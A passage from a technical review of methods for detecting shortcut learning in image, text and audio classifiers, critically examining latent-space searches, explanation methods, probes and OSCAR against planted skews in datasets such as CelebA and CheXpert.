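where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For d = 10 this is 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The method's scores of 0.23 to 0.25 are no better than that, and their spread is also what random directions would produce. On this measure, the experiment gives no evidence that the method found the shortcut at any skew, so it cannot show that skew made the shortcut easier to find.

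The method avoided the target, with cosines of about 0.10, compared with 0.26 expected by chance. This accounts for its advantage on Δcos, which increases as a direction moves away from the target, even if the direction gets no closer to the shortcut. A random direction at right angles to the target would have an expected cosine with the shortcut of 0.27, and therefore an expected Δcos of 0.27, about twice the method's score. On dSprites, where the latent space also has 10 dimensions, the method's cosine with the shortcut was 0.17, below chance.

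The search did find directions that change the classifier's output. At S = 0.9 on SmallNORB, the output changed by an average of 0.13 per step along them, against 0.06 along the true shortcut direction and 0.05 along the target direction. Li and Xu suggest that the directions found change the shortcut and the target together. But their cosines imply that these two attributes together make up only about 11% of the squared length of a typical direction, against 20% for a random one. A small component can still have a large effect on the output, but most of each direction must correspond to something else. The change per step also did not grow with the skew, and was 0.13 at the two lower skews and 0.12 at the two higher ones. If the search were finding the shortcut, the change should have grown as the classifier relied on the shortcut more.

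Part of the explanation may be that the loss counts rises and falls in the prediction alike. The sequences for these datasets had 20 images, and a probability that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over 20 images changes by only 0.053 per step. An average change of 0.13 would require the probability to swing back and forth. Some of the targets were continuous quantities, such as the viewing angle, and their predictions may have a wider range, so the averages do not prove that this happened. Still, the loss would favour a direction along which the prediction changes erratically over one along which it moves smoothly from one answer to the other.

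The cosine may also understate how well the method works, because several directions can change the same visible attribute. Li and Xu show images from one randomly chosen setting in each collection. In one, a toy car turns into a plane, and in the other, a heart turns into an ellipse. Both changes match the true shortcut, yet the cosines were only 0.13 and 0.05. A better test would count how often viewers name the right attribute at each skew, including S = 0.5.

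### Faces and the user study

The results on faces are stronger. Li and Xu trained one gender classifier on CelebA and another on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 high-quality photographs of faces, without adding any skew. They searched each classifier with two generators, one trained on FFHQ and one on CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA. The method's average cosine with the reference direction was 0.06 for the CelebA classifier and 0.17 for the FFHQ classifier. Both are above the 0.035 expected of a random direction in the 512-dimensional latent space, which has a standard deviation of 0.027.

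The second average depends heavily on one of the four combinations. Searching the FFHQ classifier with the CelebA-HQ generator gave a cosine of 0.28, which a random direction would practically never reach. The other three cosines were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07, and a random direction would exceed each of these 10% to 30% of the time. Li and Xu also repeated the search from three random starting points with the FFHQ generator. The average was 0.08 for both classifiers, which suggests a weak signal. They report no such repeat for the combination that gave 0.28.

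The reference direction is also less certain than on the simple images, because nobody knows which attributes the two classifiers rely on. Li and Xu considered age, smiling, glasses and pose, and chose the one whose direction changed the classifier's output most when they moved along it. The search maximises the same quantity, so a high cosine shows that it can find a strong direction from this list, but not that the attribute was skewed in the training data.

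The researchers then entered all four attributes as known and searched for another. The resulting images changed in lighting, or in baldness for men and hair length for women. In the lighting example, beards changed too. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) gives some support to the finding about hair, using a different method. It grouped real photographs without a generator and found that a CelebA gender classifier did worse on men with more visible hair.

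To check their own interpretation of the changes, Li and Xu asked ten people to name the most noticeable attribute in 40 sequences of faces and 40 of other subjects, without telling them which method had made each sequence. For Li and Xu's method, the most common answer in three of the four face settings was either lighting or baldness/hair length, and in one of these three, baldness/hair length made up 68% of the answers. In the fourth setting, the most common answer was age, which the penalty should have excluded, followed by skin tone with 36%. For classifiers of objects and scenes, people mostly named the shade of a cat's fur, whether a tower was the Eiffel Tower, the layout of a conference room and the number of beds in a bedroom. For the Hessian Penalty's sequences, people more often gave scattered answers, named a known attribute or answered "cannot tell".

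The study shows that people can often agree on what changes in the images. It does not test whether that attribute causes the change in the classifier's output, and a less noticeable attribute that changes at the same time could be the cause. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) asks people to find biases in a synthetic dataset whose biases are known to the researchers, so their answers can be checked.

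### How skew could hide the attribute

Higher skew should help the search by making the classifier rely more on the shortcut. It could also hinder the search, because an auditor who estimates the target direction from skewed photographs may get a direction that mixes the target attribute with the shortcut.

A simple case shows how. Suppose hair colour and gender have perpendicular directions of equal length in the latent space, e_t and e_b, and the four groups of photographs cluster around ±e_t ± e_b. The difference between the average code of blond people and that of everyone else is then proportional to

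e_t + (2S − 1)e_b.

At S = 0.5 this direction is hair colour alone. At S = 0.99 it mixes hair colour and gender almost equally, so the penalty pushes the search towards a direction at right angles to the mixture. In the plane of the two attributes, that direction is e_b − (2S − 1)e_t, and moving along it makes a person look more like a woman and less blond. If the classifier's score gives weight c to hair colour and weight s to gender, this movement changes the score in proportion to s − (2S − 1)c. At S = 0.99, the score of a classifier with equal weights would hardly change, although the classifier relies heavily on gender.

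*Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers used biased data to train a linear classifier of the target in a generator's latent space. When they moved images along the resulting direction, the spurious attributes changed along with the target.

Li and Xu anticipated the objection. They replied first that the penalty is soft, so the direction found may still overlap with the target. They also tried forcing an exact right angle between the two, but the optimisation then failed to find the shortcut.

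Li and Xu's main reply was to train the SmallNORB generators on data with the same skew as the classifiers, S = 0.9. The cosine with the shortcut was 0.24, compared with 0.23 for balanced generators, and Δcos was 0.11, compared with 0.12. Both baselines got worse on Δcos, and Li and Xu take this as evidence that the method still works. But its scores could also have stayed about the same because they were at chance to begin with. The skewed generators clearly weakened the signal that the search follows, since moving one step along the true shortcut direction changed the classifier's output by only 0.02, down from 0.06.

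Li and Xu still used balanced images to calculate the reference directions, and the target direction in the penalty seems to come from the same calculation. The experiment therefore doesn't test how well the method works for an auditor whose only labelled images are skewed.

An auditor can also choose a better latent space. Li and Xu used StyleGAN, a face generator with an input space of random numbers and an intermediate space in which attributes are easier to separate. They found baldness and hair length only in the intermediate space. An auditor could therefore miss an attribute by searching the wrong latent space, even with the right classifier and generator.

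Li and Xu also suggest training the generator and the classifier on different data. The two attributes may then be less closely linked in the generator than in the classifier. They suspect this explains the cosine of 0.28, which came from such a combination. The evidence is mixed, because the other such combination, the CelebA classifier with the FFHQ generator, gave only 0.05.

The last option is a generator that produces only one value of the target. Li and Xu's cat generator, for instance, makes only cats, so there is no target direction to avoid and the method can drop the penalty. For hair colour, this would mean one generator for blond people and another for everyone else. Li and Xu acknowledge that the search can still find only attributes that vary in the generator's training data. If all the blond people in the training photographs are women, the generator might never produce a blond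 man.

### Later methods that propose attributes and test them

More recent methods separate the search for candidate attributes from the test of whether the classifier uses them. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) starts from a ready-made dictionary of directions in the activations of a large pretrained image network. The method moves an image's activations along one direction at a time and uses a generator to turn the result back into a picture. A direction ranks higher when its edited pictures change the decision of the classifier being tested and measurably change the intended feature. The second condition guards against directions that affect the classifier by altering some other feature.

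The researchers tested the method on a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, using a dictionary of 6,144 directions. The most active direction in these images was "trains", which doesn't explain how the classifier tells the two apart. The ranking identified rail tracks, with 40 verified changes of decision, and graffiti, which other researchers had already reported as a shortcut for freight cars. The edited pictures showed that the direction labeled "tracks" actually represented a central view down a receding track. When the researchers retrained the classifier to ignore this feature, average accuracy over the groups formed by class and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. The improvement supports the finding, although the classifier's weakness was small.

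Language models can also propose the attributes. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave a language model tools to generate and edit images and to read a classifier's scores. The agent proposes an attribute, tests it and describes its conclusion. A separate check then generates ten images that should score high according to the description and ten that should score low. If the classifier's scores do not match the description, the agent revises it, for up to ten rounds. The agent needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradients, though in this setup it also sees the highest-scoring real images. The agent reported that CLIP, a widely used image and text model, recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

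In five test models that required two attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, the agent found both in 80% of cases. In five others that accepted either attribute, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding the first. It also did worse on unusual associations, such as an apron detector that favours men. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's prior associations limit what it proposes. If so, the agent is least useful for finding unfamiliar biases, which are the reason for this kind of search.

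*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the words of a prompt until an image generator produces pictures that the classifier assigns strongly to one class. A second model captions 50 such pictures and writes a report on the classifier's likely biases. The method needs gradients but no training data. In one test, the researchers trained two classifiers to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties, one on balanced data and the other on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older. People rated the reports on the skewed classifier at 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5, and those on the balanced one at about 3.9. The raters knew about the bias in the data, so the scores do not measure how often a reader would have detected it unaided.

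In a second test of *DEXTER*, Carnemolla and colleagues used the words it found to sort the CelebA training photographs into groups, then trained a hair-colour classifier to do well on the group with the lowest accuracy. Accuracy on the worst group reached 91.3%, compared with 47.7% after ordinary training and 90.0% when the same kind of training used the true group labels. The words were therefore about as useful as the annotations for finding the photographs that an ordinary classifier handles poorly.

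The same approach extends to text and to repairing classifiers. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to propose surface patterns in unlabelled training texts, each with a short program that checks for it. It then tests the candidate patterns with edited texts. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) detects unknown biases, then edits images to create the bias-conflicting examples that the training data lack.

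Two methods came between Li and Xu's search and these systems. In *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023), the user lists candidate attributes in words, and the method uses generated images to measure the classifier's sensitivity to each one. *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) needs no list because it optimises directions in the generator's latent space, as Li and Xu did.

### When the search exploits the classifier's quirks

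Any method that looks for the largest change in a classifier's output may find a peculiarity of the classifier instead of an attribute the classifier generally uses. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can happen even when every generated image looks realistic, because a classifier's output can vary erratically among realistic images. The paper's remedy is to train a smoother copy of the classifier and follow the copy's gradients, while still checking whether the original changes its decision.

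They also produce several different edits of each image and prevent each new edit from repeating an earlier one. For a hair-colour classifier, one edit changes the decision from "blond" to "not blond" by darkening the hair, and another does so by adding a beard. The first edit alone would have revealed only the core feature. Like the orthogonality penalty, this procedure keeps the search from returning the obvious answer, but does not require a direction for the target.

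A person or a model still has to decide whether each edit changes a core feature or a shortcut. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) compares several ways of deciding this before the edited images go back into training, including a person, a network trained on data without the spurious correlation and, as a control, random choices. The control shows whether an improvement comes from correct judgements or from having more images. The network is useful for experiments, but an auditor could train one only with data that already lack the unknown correlation.

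### Tests that vary the reliance or the skew

Li and colleagues tested their agent on 130 models built to rely on an attribute to an adjustable degree. Each model combines an object detector with a detector for the attribute, and lowers the score when the attribute is missing. The agent's descriptions predicted the models' scores better at a reliance strength of 0.9 than at 0.5, so stronger reliance was easier to detect. Part of this difference comes from the measure rather than the agent's search, because even a correct description predicted the scores less well at 0.5. The reliance did not come from training on skewed data, so the experiment cannot show how skewed the data must be for the agent to succeed.

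*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that requires the auditor to name the suspected shortcut, so it does not discover attributes. A generator adds the shortcut to each test image or removes it, for instance by erasing a pacemaker from a chest X-ray. The researchers varied the skew by training classifiers on data in which 50% (the balanced control), 75% or 100% of the positive examples had the shortcut. The table gives the average absolute change in the classifier's confidence after the edit.

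| Target and shortcut | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler marks | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Age, smile | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The change grew with the skew in all four tasks, a pattern that Li and Xu's experiment failed to establish. Most of the growth came after 75% skew. The change exceeded the balanced control by only 0.01 to 0.04 at 75%, but by 0.10 to 0.24 at 100%. The experiment included no classifiers between those two levels, so it cannot show whether the measured reliance rises steadily or accelerates near 100%, as the errors did in Müller and Berens's medical images.

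The balanced classifiers' confidence also changed, by up to 0.14, probably because the edits altered more than the shortcut or because the classifiers reacted to small disturbances. Without a balanced classifier for comparison, an auditor might wrongly attribute the whole 0.17 change in the smile classifier trained at 75% to a shortcut. Averaging the signed changes removes some of this noise, because random increases and decreases cancel. Erasing pacemakers lowered the average confidence in an enlarged heart by 0.40 in the classifier trained at 100% and by 0.14 in the one trained at 75%, but left it almost unchanged in the balanced classifier.

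This test needs no diagnoses for the test images. It also needs no real patients who break the usual pattern, because the generator produces the missing combinations. But Weng and colleagues warn that a generator trained on skewed images may change signs of the disease along with the shortcut. To reduce this risk, they limited each edit to a small region of the image. This works better for a pacemaker than for an attribute such as gender, which affects the whole face. For the medical images, they also trained the network that guides the edits only on patients with the disease, so it could not learn to use the disease as a sign of the shortcut.

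## Experiments that test explanations and probes on planted shortcuts

Weng and colleagues compared their classifier with a balanced one to help interpret their edited images. The same kind of comparison can test the tools that auditors commonly apply to trained models, such as attribution maps and probes. Experimenters train one model on data with a planted shortcut and another on data without it, and confirm that only the first relies on the shortcut. They then apply the tool to both models and check whether it can distinguish them. The test is harder if the tool must work for someone who doesn't know which shortcut to look for.

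### Explanations of models with a planted artefact

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, applied this design to X-rays of children's hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added an artefact (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To measure a model's reliance on the artefact, they added it to images the model had not assigned to that class and counted how often the model's answer switched to that class. Shortcut models switched more than 85% of the time, while clean models switched less than 10% of the time for every artefact.

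The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, a concept method called TCAV, and influence functions. TCAV needs example images of a concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag. It finds the direction in the model's activations that separates these examples from other images, then calculates how sensitive a class's score is to movement along that direction. Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affected the model's prediction on a given test image.

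They compared attribution maps by structural similarity, an index of how alike two images look, and treated scores of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. The ideal map marks only the artefact. Guided Backpropagation has its own columns because its scores differed from those of the other three mapping methods.

| Maps compared | Tag, three methods | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, three methods | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
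|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model and ideal map | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Clean model and ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 | – | – |
| Shortcut and clean model, artefact present | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |
| Shortcut and clean model, artefact absent | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |

When an image contained the tag, the shortcut models' maps marked it fairly well, so an auditor who suspected the tag could have confirmed the suspicion. The auditor could also have raised a false alarm, because the clean models' maps resembled the ideal map almost as much, even though those models ignored the tag. For the blur, even the shortcut models' maps looked little like the ideal map.

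An auditor who has only images without the artefact could detect the shortcut from the maps only if they looked wrong in some other way. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert such an auditor to the tag or the stripes. Their similarity scores of 0.35–0.39 are hard to interpret, because they count as weak on their own scale, so the two models' maps did differ. They did not measure the similarity between the maps of two clean models trained from different starting weights, which would show how much of the difference came from the shortcut.

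TCAV identified the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It also produced fewer false alarms than the maps. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of shortcut and clean models did not differ significantly. An auditor therefore has to think of the tag before TCAV can find it. A related method, ACE, generates concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

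When the test image contained an artefact, influence functions gave a signal for all three types, including the blur, in that more of the top-ranked training images also contained it. But a common check on such rankings is whether the top training images share the test image's class. The shortcut models did better on this check than the clean ones, so an auditor who relied on it would have gained confidence in a defective model.

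The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating of a shortcut model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds, so the explanations reduced confidence but not enough for people to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among people who had both a warning and TCAV scores.

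### Information that people cannot see in an explanation

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that an explanation may contain evidence of a shortcut that neither structural similarity nor a person detects. To show the similarity measure's weakness, they made two versions of artificial attribution maps for a stripe shortcut. In the ideal version, shortcut models' maps mark the stripe and clean models' maps mark the object, while in the useless version every map is random noise. The similarity between shortcut and clean models' maps was about 0.99 in both versions, so the measure could not distinguish ideal maps from noise on these images.

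They instead trained a second classifier to predict, from one explanation, whether the model it explains relied on the shortcut. For each artefact, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The score is the second classifier's accuracy, so 50% means that the explanation contains no usable information. The ideal maps scored 82% and the noise scored 51%.

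They then tested real explanations on two collections of simple shapes, using a square, a stripe or random noise as the artefact. On flat shapes, the second classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time from attribution maps, 80% to 89% from influential training examples and 71% to 74% from extracted concepts. On three-dimensional shapes, it was right 99% to 100% of the time from maps, 68% to 87% from influential examples and 57% to 72% from concepts. Its accuracy from these maps was still at least 98% when the image had no artefact and belonged to a class that the artefact had never accompanied, even though a person looking at those maps would see nothing unusual.

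The result does not show that an auditor could detect an unknown shortcut, because the second classifier learned from 70 models trained with the same artefact as the test models, and someone had to know the artefact to make them. A stronger test would train the classifier on models whose training images contained a stripe and test it on models whose training images contained a square. The clean models were trained on data without the artefact, so the second classifier may have detected that the artefact was in a model's training data, whether or not the model relied on it. Including models trained with the artefact spread equally over all classes would separate the two possibilities.

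### A series of skews on faces and X-rays

Both studies compare two extremes, a model that relies strongly on the artefact and one that ignores it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) instead trains networks at six levels of skew. Its method, OSCAR, compares the network under audit with two others, both trained on the same set of images, which is balanced for the shortcut attribute. The reference network learns the same target as the audited network, and the attribute network learns to predict the shortcut attribute. When the target is hair colour and the shortcut attribute is gender, the reference network is a hair-colour classifier and the attribute network is a gender classifier.

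For each network, the auditor makes an attribution map of every test image, divides the image into regions and ranks the regions by average attribution. The median rank of each region over all test images gives a profile of which regions the network relies on. If the audited network uses gender, its profile should resemble the gender classifier's.

Some resemblance would exist anyway, because hair-colour and gender classifiers both pay more attention to the head than to the background. OSCAR therefore uses linear regression to remove the part of each profile that the reference network's profile can explain, and correlates what is left. This is a partial correlation. If T is the audited network's profile, A the attribute network's and B the reference network's, and r is the ordinary correlation between two profiles, it equals

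ρ = (r_TA − r_TB r_AB)/√((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)).

A value near 1 means that the audited network departs from the reference network in the direction of the attribute network.

The researchers tested OSCAR on hair colour and gender in CelebA, and on pleural effusion and sex in CheXpert. The most skewed training sets had 4,975 images in each aligned group and 25 in each conflicting group, so S was 0.995. They then raised the number of conflicting images in steps while keeping the total at 10,000. They used two image networks pretrained on ImageNet, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, and measured everything on balanced test sets.

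Worst-group accuracy and the partial correlation both tracked the skew. At the strongest skew, worst-group accuracy was 21% for ResNet50 and 17% for InceptionV3 on CelebA, and 26% and 35% on CheXpert. It rose as the researchers added conflicting images. With the image cut into a grid of 16 × 16 blocks, the partial correlation started at 0.96 for ResNet50 and 0.85 for InceptionV3 on CelebA, and at 0.91 and 0.79 on CheXpert. It fell as the data became more balanced, dropping below zero on CelebA and to about zero on CheXpert.

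The researchers also trained a linear probe to predict gender or sex from the activations just before each network's last layer. The table gives the probe's AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Conflicting images per group | S | CelebA, ResNet50 | CelebA, InceptionV3 | CheXpert, ResNet50 | CheXpert, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.944 | 0.924 | 0.877 |
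| 500 | 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.955 | 0.917 | 0.817 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.978 | 0.952 | 0.901 | 0.792 |
| 1,500 | 0.70 | 0.977 | 0.945 | 0.899 | 0.780 |
| 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.908 | 0.773 |
| 2,500 | 0.50 | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.909 | 0.758 |

On CelebA the probe did almost equally well at every skew. Its AUROC was 0.982 on the ResNet50 classifier that got only 21% of its worst group right, and 0.972 on the one trained on balanced data. The exception was InceptionV3 on CheXpert, where the AUROC fell steadily from 0.877 to 0.758. On brain scans, with Alzheimer's disease as the target and sex as the shortcut, the AUROC varied between 0.72 and 0.80 without a steady trend.

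### Why encoding is poor evidence of reliance

A probe can miss a large change in how much a classifier relies on an attribute. Suppose the network's last layer computes its score as w·h, where h is the list of activations and w the list of weights. If women's activations differ from men's by δ on average, gender changes the average score by w·δ. The accuracy of a probe that predicts gender from h depends on how large δ is compared with the other variation in h, not on w. Training on balanced data can bring w·δ close to zero while leaving δ unchanged.

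Other factors also keep δ large. Pretraining on ImageNet gives the network many features that describe faces, and features that help it recognise hair colour, such as the shape and extent of the hair, also differ between men and women. Gender is easy to recognise in these photographs: the researchers' gender classifiers were right 98% of the time. When the AUROC is already near 1, skew can raise it only slightly.

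Sex is harder to recognise in chest X-rays, where the InceptionV3 sex classifier was right 89% of the time. The target classifier may therefore have learned more about sex when the skew made it useful for prediction. But ResNet50's AUROC on the same X-rays fell only from 0.924 to 0.909, so the probe's sensitivity depends on the network as well as the images. The balanced ResNet50 also has a higher AUROC than the most skewed InceptionV3. An auditor who had only one network's AUROC would need to compare it with that of a balanced network of the same design to know whether it was high.

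Achara and colleagues deleted the direction that the probe had found and checked whether the predictions changed, a test they adapted from work on clinical models. The predictions hardly changed, even in the skewed networks with low worst-group accuracy. The researchers infer that the networks rely on the attribute through many features at once, so deleting one direction leaves the others in place. The same problem could affect the method that Delzer and Bender describe, which measures how the output changes along the probe's direction, because a weak effect along that one direction does not rule out reliance on the attribute.

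### Interpreting the partial correlation

OSCAR's partial correlation fell as the skew decreased, but its size does not measure how much the network relies on the shortcut. Suppose the attribute and reference profiles have a correlation of 0.2. A heavily skewed network might have a correlation of 0.9 with the attribute profile and 0.3 with the reference, which gives ρ = 0.90. A nearly balanced network might have correlations of 0.1 and 0.95, which gives ρ = −0.29. The reference explains 90% of the variation in the second network's audited profile, so ρ depends entirely on the remaining 10%, and even that small remainder can produce a large correlation of either sign.

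This may help explain the negative values on CelebA. Achara and colleagues interpret them as a sign that gender shows in specific parts of the face, so a network that stops using gender departs from the gender classifier in a consistent pattern. They suggest that no such pattern arises on CheXpert because sex affects the whole image. But the CelebA reference network's training set was not fully balanced. The researchers had only 1,374 images of blond men for it, compared with 2,500 images in each other group, which leaves a correlation of 0.15 between hair colour and gender. At S = 0.6, the correlation in the audited network's training data is 0.20. The two networks should therefore be similar enough that most of the remainder reflects chance differences in training.

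The researchers say that at most 1,374 images of blond men were available for training, yet they list sets in the series with 1,500 and 2,000 images per conflicting group. Either some photographs appeared more than once or the groups were smaller than stated.

The significance test probably also overstates how certain the correlations are. It shuffles the regions at random 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled profiles correlate as strongly as the real ones, which treats the regions as independent. But the last convolutional block of ResNet50 outputs a grid of only 7 × 7 cells for a photograph of this size. OSCAR enlarges the map made from that grid and can cut it into several hundred regions, so neighbouring regions have similar values.

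OSCAR can work even when people cannot see the shortcut, which is an advantage over looking at maps one by one. Clinicians generally cannot tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, yet the partial correlation in the brain scan experiment was 0.89. However, the images must line up so that a region covers the same part of the face or chest in each one. The auditor must also name the attribute, have labels for it and find enough conflicting examples to train a balanced reference network.

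That last requirement is hardest to meet when the skew is strong. A training set of 10,000 images at S = 0.995 has only 50 conflicting images, and the researchers could build a balanced set because they had a larger collection. For the brain scans, the skewed training set had just six people in the two conflicting groups. Someone who has balanced, labelled test images can measure worst-group accuracy directly. OSCAR adds information about where in the image the shortcut lies.

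### Locating the shortcut in the image

The partial correlation is an average over regions, so OSCAR can show how much each region contributes to it. In networks trained on the most skewed CelebA data, the largest contributions came from the lower part of the face. As the data became more balanced, the largest contributions shifted towards the hair. On CheXpert, the contributions were spread over most of the image.

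To test whether the regions matter, Achara and colleagues reduced the weight of shortcut regions inside the network and increased the weight of regions that the audited and reference networks shared. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 21% to 75% for ResNet50 and from 17% to 38% for InceptionV3. When the weights were applied to the wrong regions, ResNet50 stayed at 21% on average. On CheXpert, applying the weights to the correct regions had little effect, raising ResNet50 from 26% to 30% and lowering InceptionV3 from 35% to 33%. Reweighting regions seems to work only when the shortcut is confined to part of the image.

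OSCAR's single profile can hide a shortcut that appears in only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore maps the shortcut regions in each image and sorts the maps into eight recurring patterns. Of the ten most typical images in one CelebA pattern, nine showed men, eight showed blond people and nine were misclassified by the network. Most of these images show blond men, the group a gender shortcut would harm. Across five datasets, the researchers estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% contained well over 20% of the errors, so an auditor could use the patterns to choose which images to inspect first.

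They also tested the maps by hiding parts of the image. With nothing hidden, the gap in ResNet50's accuracy between its best and worst groups was 28 points on CelebA and 41 points on CheXpert, both at S = 0.9. If a network relies on the regions marked as shortcuts, hiding them should narrow this gap. On CelebA, hiding them widened ResNet50's gap by 1 point, whereas hiding the regions marked as relevant to the target widened it by 42 points. On CheXpert, hiding the shortcut regions of each image narrowed the gap by 12 points for ResNet50 and widened it by 3 points for a vision transformer. These results support the maps of target regions better than the maps of shortcut regions.

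One reason may be that the method counts a region towards the shortcut when the audited and attribute networks both rank it higher than the reference predicts, or when both rank it lower. Hair could therefore appear on a shortcut map because both networks make little use of it. Other shortcuts aren't confined to regions that can be hidden. Differences in staining and scanners between hospitals, for example, affect the whole image. When the target was cancer in tissue samples and the shortcut was the hospital, hiding the marked regions widened the gap by 4 to 10 points.

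*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither a named attribute nor a reference network. A vision transformer can process an image with a patch missing, so the method removes each of the 196 patches in turn and records how far the confidence in the correct class falls. It then divides the largest fall outside a hand-drawn box around the object by the largest fall inside the box. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the object.

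Kang and colleagues compared three networks on 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three classified correctly. The average ratio was 0.64 for a network trained on labels, 0.35 for one pretrained with a method called DINO and 0.68 for one pretrained by reconstructing missing patches. The three had the same architecture, so the training method changed which parts of the photographs they relied on. In some of the photographs with the highest ratios, the influential patches covered a watermark, so an auditor could have found this shortcut without suspecting it beforehand.

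High ratios also had causes other than shortcuts. The classes with the highest averages included space bars, ping-pong balls and ice-hockey pucks. Some of these objects fill only one patch, and a photograph of a space bar looks much like one of a typewriter keyboard. The method also assumes that the shortcut lies outside the object. It would work poorly for hair colour if the box covered the whole head, because beards and make-up would count as part of the object. Removing one patch may have no effect if many others show the same background. The ImageNet tests had no planted shortcut, so they do not measure how many shortcuts the method misses.

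### Naming candidate shortcuts in words

A person still has to decide what the marked region of a map represents. For text, *UNMASK* avoids this by starting from patterns described in words. It uses a program to search the training data for each pattern, and keeps the pattern if its association with a label is significant in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often for texts that contain the pattern but have a different label. If so, a language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label falls, the method counts the pattern as a shortcut.

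The researchers tested this on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Nobody had planted shortcuts in MNLI, but earlier studies had identified several. The method recovered the main ones, including shared words as a sign that the second sentence follows and negation as a sign of contradiction. Of ten patterns associated with a label, the edits confirmed nine as shortcuts in the language model BERT and six in its successor RoBERTa, so the two networks relied on different patterns despite learning from the same data.

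A strong association between a pattern and a label did not guarantee that a classifier used the pattern. One pattern had "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. Its odds ratio with its label was 10, but removing it affected neither model. In the symmetric two-label case, the odds ratio equals (S/(1 − S))², where S is the skew, so 10 would correspond to a skew of 0.76. The word "never" alone had an odds ratio of 2.9 with contradiction, equivalent to a skew of 0.63.

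Film reviews served as a negative control. Words of praise are associated with positive reviews because they express the opinion the classifier should recognise. The method found patterns with average odds ratios of about 5, but the edits confirmed none of the 13 the researchers could test. Replacing one word of praise with another left the prediction almost unchanged.

On a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the method recovered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, without using their annotations. It missed "male" and "female". Retraining BERT's last layer with groups defined by the discovered patterns raised its worst-group accuracy from 59% to 72%. Earlier work that used the human annotations reached 70%.

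Stronger skew makes the association easier to find in the data, but it leaves fewer texts for the check on over-prediction. That check needs conflicting examples, which are texts that contain the pattern but have an unusual label. At S = 1 there are none, so the method as described could not pass the pattern on to the editing stage. An auditor could skip the check and go straight to editing, but would then have to edit texts for more candidate patterns.

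The auditor doesn't have to name the shortcut in advance. The shortcut can also be a property of the whole text, such as its length, because a program can measure that. But a program cannot easily check for tone or topic, so the method misses shortcuts of that kind. In a human check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the right answer. When several patterns occur in the same text, the method removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each one contributes.

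In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. They selected recordings in which a second sound accompanied the target. In one version of the data, every applause clip also contained laughter, and no other clip did. They made similar sets for dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with male speech and liquids with female speech, along with clean versions of all five.

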